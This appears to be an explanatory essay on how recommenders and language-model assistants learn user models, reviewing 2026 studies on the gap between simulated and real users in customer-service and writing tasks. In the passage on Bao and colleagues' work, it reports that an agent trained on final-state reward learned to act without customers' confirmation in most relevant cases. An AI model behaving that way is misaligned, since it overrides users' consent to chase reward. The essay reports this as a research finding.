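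- **Choose better videos for the trial.** The best ones are enjoyable and also reveal differences in taste, but a video that everyone likes reveals little.

Cen and colleagues call a platform "trustworthy" if users gain nothing by steering and passive users receive at least a certain payoff. The second condition matters because a feed of videos that everyone hates would also give users no reason to steer. To make platforms trustworthy, they recommend offering a choice of algorithms and making it easy for users to say what is wrong with their feed.

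The user who wants less cooking could then ask for an even mix and watch every cooking video she likes, so her viewing record would again show her real taste. TikTok's "Not Interested" button is only a partial solution. Users have to open the share menu or hold down on a video to find it, and in the audit, pressing it removed almost all videos on the topic from the feed. The auditors' program pressed it for every cooking video it identified, so they didn't test whether pressing it occasionally would give her an even mix.

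## Language-model assistants that meet users unlike their simulated ones

Recommenders learn from the people who use them, but developers increasingly train and test language-model assistants on simulated users, because recruiting people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. A second language model receives a description of what the user wants, then plays the user by writing messages and reacting to what the assistant does.

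The simulator is an implicit user model because it assigns a probability to each message the user might send next, given the user's goal and the conversation so far. Training reinforces whatever works with the simulator, so the assistant learns to act as if real users behave like simulated ones, even though it never uses Bayes' rule to infer a user's goal from this model. If every simulated customer gives an order number in the first message, the assistant has no chance to learn what to do when a customer doesn't.

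Simulated and real users differ mainly in how cooperative, open and patient they are, not in how much they plan. A customer who forgets to mention the order number usually isn't trying to influence what the assistant learns, so the simulated customer and the real one are both passive. Milli and Dragan's ranking therefore can't be used to judge whether it is worse to train an assistant on easy users and deploy it with difficult ones, or the reverse. Planning is mostly missing from these experiments. The simulators stay fixed while the assistant trains, so they can't learn over several weeks to steer it, as some people do with their video feeds.

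### How much easier simulated users are

τ-bench is a test for customer-service agents at an airline and an online shop. Each task gives the customer a goal and some facts, and gives the agent a database and a set of company rules. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, compared the success of one agent, built on GPT-5.5, with different customers.

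| Who played the customer | Tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|
| **Real people** | 63.6 per cent |
| **Three large commercial models** | 82.4 to 84.4 per cent |
| **Two small open models without special training** | 47.6 and 48.7 per cent |
| **Models trained to imitate users** | Within 10.3 points of the figure for real people |

The agent failed on about 36 per cent of tasks with people, but on only 16 to 18 per cent when commercial models played the customer. A developer who tested only with those models would underestimate the failure rate by about half.

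Phan and colleagues also grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the size of the difference in success within each group. For the commercial models, this average was between 18.8 and 20.8 percentage points, exactly the same as the overall gap. The two can match only if the simulated customers were at least as easy as people in every group, so the gap doesn't come from a few odd tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how 451 people and 31 simulators behave as customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people played the customer in each task.

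| Kind of behaviour | How simulated users differed from people |
|---|---|
| **Communication style** | More uniform and more cooperative |
| **Giving information** | Gave complete information at the start |
| **Clarification** | Showed little genuine uncertainty |
| **Reaction to errors** | Quietly tried something else instead of objecting |

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) compares messages from human and simulated shop customers. People wrote an average of 9 words per message and 20 in their first message, while the benchmark's default simulator wrote 55 and 72.

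Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined the four kinds of behaviour with task success and survey ratings in an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. The models also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's overall quality by 18 per cent of the rating scale.

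The gap in task success depends on the simulator. By the same difficulty-group measure, success with GPT-4o as the customer differed from success with people by 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. With GPT-5.1, the difference was 17.2 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues adapted this measure from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which also found that success rates differ between simulated and real users. That paper studied how simulators' accuracy varies between demographic groups as well.

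### Whether a good score means a good simulator

A simulator can match people on average and still be a poor substitute for them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this using real sessions in which people and agents had built things such as web apps and documents. They had a simulator replay each user's part with a new agent. In some replays they changed the simulator's instructions to introduce faults, ten in all, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal, dropping the user's requirements or favouring one agent.

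They then checked whether four existing sets of measures gave the faulty replays lower scores. Two sets each detected six of the ten faults, one detected five, and the set adapted from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study detected none. No set detected a simulator that favoured one agent, although that bias changed the agents' ranking. Some combined scores rose when the simulator approved broken work.

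This is less surprising than it sounds for measures that compare averages, because a simulated user who asks for the wrong product in a natural tone, with messages of normal length, doesn't change the average tone or length. The measures can also overstate a difference. In the word counts from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, the default simulator used emotional language more often than people did, though few readers would find a polite 55-word message especially emotional.

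Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built a new set of measures that caught all ten planted faults. They had designed the measures with these gaps in mind, so faults that nobody planted would be a harder test. When they applied the measures to six simulators on 351 real sessions, no simulator was best at everything, and the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the users.

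A more direct test is to train an assistant with each simulator and see how well it works with people. The designer has to choose which users to simulate, and can simulate several kinds if they don't know what the real users will be like.

### Training on varied users as a hedge

Suppose a share w of the training conversations is with easy users and the rest is with difficult ones. Training then looks for a single policy π that maximises

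w × U(easy, π) + (1 − w) × U(difficult, π)

where U is the average reward with that kind of user. The assistant isn't told which kind of user it has, but it can read the conversation so far. The best policy would therefore change its behaviour as the messages reveal the user's type. It would be the same policy that a Bayesian system would choose if it had a mixture user model with a prior weight of w on easy users.

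A Bayesian mixture has explicit weights that a designer can inspect, and its log-loss guarantee limits how much worse its predictions can be than those of the better model. What a trained assistant has learned about recognising users is instead spread across its parameters, and there is no bound on its loss because nothing ensures that training gets close to the best policy.

If training did find the best policy, there would be a limit on the price of hedging. Compare the best policy for the mixture with the best policy for easy users alone. The first must do at least as well on the mixture, which can be rearranged to give

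loss with easy users ≤ ((1 − w) / w) × gain with difficult users

In theory, an assistant trained on equal shares of easy and difficult users can't lose more with the easy users than it gains with the difficult ones. Real training can break this rule, so the rule helps diagnose problems. If an assistant trained on varied users does worse with both kinds, the loss comes from training that failed to find a good policy, or from a policy that doesn't carry over to new tasks, rather than from hedging.

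The hedge also requires simulated users who really differ. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, argue that simulators behave like one generic user partly because the descriptions they receive leave too much out. In their study, a model wrote a description of the user in a real conversation, a simulator played that user from the description, and a judge rated how closely the two users' behaviour matched. The average rating was 3.4 out of 10, and it rose to 6.1 after ten rounds of comparing the conversations and correcting the description. A designer who merely asks for a hundred different customers may therefore get many who behave alike.

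### Changing only the simulator

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small, 3-billion-parameter assistant, varying only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two judge models scored each simulated conversation, and training reinforced the behaviour that scored well.

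In the main test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. They took at least five turns and chose the better response each time.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with role-play against untrained** | 50.6 per cent | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| **Trained with the WildChat simulator against untrained** | 58.1 per cent | 54.3 to 61.8 |
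| **Trained with the WildChat simulator against trained with role-play** | 57.3 per cent | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the role-playing model improved the assistant's results with that model, but people noticed no improvement. Training with the WildChat simulator produced a moderate gain with people. Each comparison involved at least 90 participants. These results are the clearest evidence so far that a better implicit user model makes an assistant better for real users.

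The researchers also paired the assistants with simulators not used in their training, including a new one based on later WildChat conversations. They added an assistant trained with a role-playing model that received a random persona each time, such as an impatient user. The scores below are out of 100, with margins of error of at most 0.4.

| Assistant trained with | Score with the plain role-playing user | Score with the new WildChat user |
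|---|---|---|
| **No simulator** | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| **Plain role-play** | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| **Role-play with personas** | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| **The first WildChat simulator** | 88.7 | 82.8 |

Adding personas lost 0.9 points with the easy user and gained 3.8 with the more realistic one. Training on WildChat users gained 9.8 points with the realistic user and lost none with the easy one. When the user was a WildChat simulator, an assistant trained on role-play fell further behind with each turn.

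Using a larger model to role-play users didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger simulator trained on real user messages from WildChat did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently but not more like a real user, while extra capacity helps a model trained on real messages capture how people write.

The benefit also varied by task. On a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations, the assistant trained on WildChat users met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained on plain role-play, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. The benchmark conversations also came from WildChat, which may favour the simulator trained on that data. The writing study with people doesn't have this problem, but it covers only the kind of task with the largest gains.

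### Adding difficult personas to customer service

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* gives the usual user simulator personas, which are instructions about how to behave. One persona might withhold the order number until asked, while another answers only one question at a time. A program writes the personas, and a language model repeatedly revises the program. The method favours versions whose users resemble real ones in 19 measured features, such as message length and how often they object, and together cover the range of real behaviour. In a blind test, 16 raters judged these simulated users to be human 80.4 per cent of the time, about as often as real people (80.0 per cent) and much more often than the default simulator (46.5 per cent).

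The researchers then trained two versions of Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, to imitate successful customer-service conversations. One version saw only conversations with the default simulator, and the other saw a mix of default users and personas. Both trained for the same number of steps. The tests used the default simulator and four difficult users not seen in training: one sceptical, one incoherent, one impatient and one confused.

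| Tasks | Test user | Trained on default users only | Trained on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shop** | Default | 67.5 per cent | 75.0 per cent |
| **Shop** | Difficult | 21.3 per cent | 25.0 per cent |
| **Airline** | Default | 65.0 per cent | 65.0 per cent |
| **Airline** | Difficult | 33.8 per cent | 41.3 per cent |
| **Both, trained together** | Default | 65.0 per cent | 65.0 per cent |
| **Both, trained together** | Difficult | 31.7 per cent | 34.1 per cent |

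(The paper prints 40.0 per cent as the airline average for the first version with difficult users, but its four entries average 33.8.)

Variety among the simulated users did not reduce success with easy users here, and it seemed to help in the shop test. But that test has only 40 tasks, so the rise from 67.5 to 75.0 per cent is three more successes. The gain with difficult users is six more successes in 160 attempts, and five of those six came with the confused user. These results are consistent with a small benefit, but they could also be due to chance.

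The same paper reports a test in which 36 people had 239 chats with the two versions, without knowing which was which. The version trained on the mix completed 36.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 29.5 per cent for the other. If we treat the chats as independent, the 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from about −5 to +19 percentage points, so the study is too small to show whether the mix improved task completion. The version trained on the mix also took actions that users didn't want in fewer chats (10.2 per cent, compared with 18.6), but its chats were longer (15.2 turns, compared with 13.5). Some of the extra length may come from the agent checking before it acts.

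Both versions did far worse with people than with default users in simulation, where they scored 65 to 75 per cent. The set-up may explain part of the gap, since the study used its own selection of tasks and ended a chat if the agent took more than 90 seconds to reply. The gap is still a reason not to treat the simulated scores as forecasts.

### Testing with nine unfamiliar simulators

Phan and colleagues built their own simulator, also called MIMESIS. They first trained it on 21 million examples of what people write to assistants, then on conversations in which people recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. From these records they identified 13 awkward habits and trained the simulator to show them at suitable moments. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements late, ignoring a clarifying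 question and dropping a request halfway through. The researchers don't assume that people do these things on purpose, which supports the view that this mismatch is mostly not strategic.

One agent trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, using the same learning method. Both were then tested in eight task environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine user simulators that were also new to them. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the other. Adding coaching notes based on the simulated user's private reactions to each reply raised its average to 31.1.

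Five of the nine test users were general-purpose models, which tend to play easy customers, and the agent trained with MIMESIS gained with all five. So there is again no sign that training with realistic users makes an agent worse with easy ones. However, the other agent may have been better with GPT-5.5, the partner it trained with, which was not among the test users. All nine test users were also programs, so this experiment shows that the agent copes with unfamiliar simulators but not that it copes better with people.

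### Training on users who leave things out

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result in *Not Every User Says It All*. To make simulated customers differ only in how much they told the agent, they had a program replace each sentence of a customer's finished message with "[inaudible]" at a probability of 0, 20 or 40 per cent. The customer's goal and knowledge stayed the same, and the customer believed that the whole message had arrived.

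The researchers trained small models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on the shop tasks from a later version of τ-bench and on ToolWOZ, in which the agent books restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. Some agents trained only with full messages, some always with deletions, and some with a mix of the three rates. They then tested every agent at every rate. The table shows how many percentage points each agent gained or lost compared with the one trained only on full messages.

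| Model and benchmark | Always 40 per cent deleted: tested on full messages | Always 40 per cent deleted: tested on 40 per cent deleted | Mixed rates: tested on full messages | Mixed rates: tested on 40 per cent deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4B, shop** | −6.8 | −2.0 | −2.9 | +1.9 |
| **4B, ToolWOZ** | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| **2B, shop** | +4.2 | +5.6 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| **2B, ToolWOZ** | −3.7 | −1.6 | −10.9 | −11.7 |

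Three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so most of these figures could be noise. No agent trained with deletions beat the standard agent at handling deletions by more than that. There is stronger evidence that training with deletions made the 4B model worse with forthcoming users on the shop tasks. Bao and colleagues compared agents trained with deletions against the standard agent at several stages of training and several test rates. The standard agent was ahead in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 7.2 points on average.

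In theory, training on a kind of user should produce the agent that serves that kind best. The third line in the proof of Milli and Dragan's ranking relies on the same idea, which holds only if the system can find the best policy. The last row of the table suggests that training did not find it. The 2B agent trained on mixed rates lost about 11 points with forthcoming users and about 12 with the least forthcoming ones. Averaged over the three rates, it completed 57.7 per cent of the tasks, while the agent trained only on full messages completed 69.3 per cent. On the training tasks, the best policy for the mixture could not have a lower average than the other agent's policy. The loss is therefore hard to explain as a trade-off between the two kinds of user, although some of it may come from poor generalisation, because the test tasks were new.

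The null result is also weaker for the smaller model. When the researchers trained it again with different settings and 40 per cent of sentences deleted, it completed 72.0 per cent of the ToolWOZ tasks at that deletion rate, up from 62.1 per cent the first time. That is higher than the 63.7 per cent for the agent trained on full messages, but the researchers did not retrain that agent with the new settings.

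### Why more practice with difficult users did not help

The agents' failures do not seem to come mainly from asking too few questions. When Bao and colleagues added an instruction to ask customers to repeat themselves if a reply seemed incomplete, agents asked five times as often after a deletion, but their success hardly changed.

The researchers also went back to 150 points in ToolWOZ conversations where a deletion seemed to have removed something important, and continued each conversation in several ways. Restoring the deleted text raised the reward by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat at that point recovered 41 per cent of that gain, compared with 12 per cent for asking after every deletion. A later check found that many of the 150 cases had been wrongly labelled, and in the 105 correct ones a single request recovered 25 per cent.

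Training on full messages also made the agent more likely to go ahead without the customer's confirmation, which the success rate doesn't show. Sometimes the deleted sentence was the customer's "yes" to a proposed change. The untrained 4B agent asked again in 74 per cent of these cases and went ahead in 18 per cent. After this training, it went ahead in 78 per cent. The reward depended only on the final state of the database, and the simulated customers nearly always agreed in the end, so the agent got no extra reward for waiting for confirmation. A real customer who had said no would consider this a serious fault.

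Changing how the agents learned did help. The standard method runs the same task several times and reinforces every turn of the attempts that went better than average, so within one attempt, asking for a missing date gets the same credit as repeating a failed search. In the new method, STAGPO, the agent writes a short note before each turn about what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. STAGPO then compares turns that began in the same situation in different attempts, and gives more credit to those that led to success.

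| STAGPO agent on ToolWOZ | Tested on full messages | Tested on 40 per cent deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **2B, trained on full messages** | 82.3 per cent | 72.9 per cent |
| **2B, trained on 40 per cent deleted** | 84.1 per cent | 76.8 per cent |
| **4B, trained on full messages** | 88.1 per cent | 80.8 per cent |
| **4B, trained on 40 per cent deleted** | 87.1 per cent | 81.5 per cent |

With this method, training on the less forthcoming customers lowered performance with the forthcoming ones by at most one point. The notes alone weren't responsible, since a 2B agent that wrote them but learned in the standard way completed only 60.1 per cent of the tasks with deletions. So the drop that Bao and colleagues first measured seems to come at least partly from the learning method, not from a conflict between serving easy and difficult users.

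That may also help explain why the other experiments found little or no harm from the mismatch. The personas and WildChat users changed how people express themselves, but most of the information needed for the task still reached the assistant eventually. Deleting sentences, by contrast, removes information that the reward depends on, so a sensible turn often ends in failure and teaches the agent the wrong lesson. The Gemma agents avoided this problem differently, by imitating only successful conversations. No study has compared these explanations directly.

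Real users who leave things out would be harder still. The "[inaudible]" marker shows the agent exactly where something is missing, but a customer who forgets to mention a deadline leaves no visible gap. The assistant would have to recognise from the conversation alone that the user doesn't say everything. A Bayesian mixture handles this part of the hedge with explicit weights, and these experiments tested it least.
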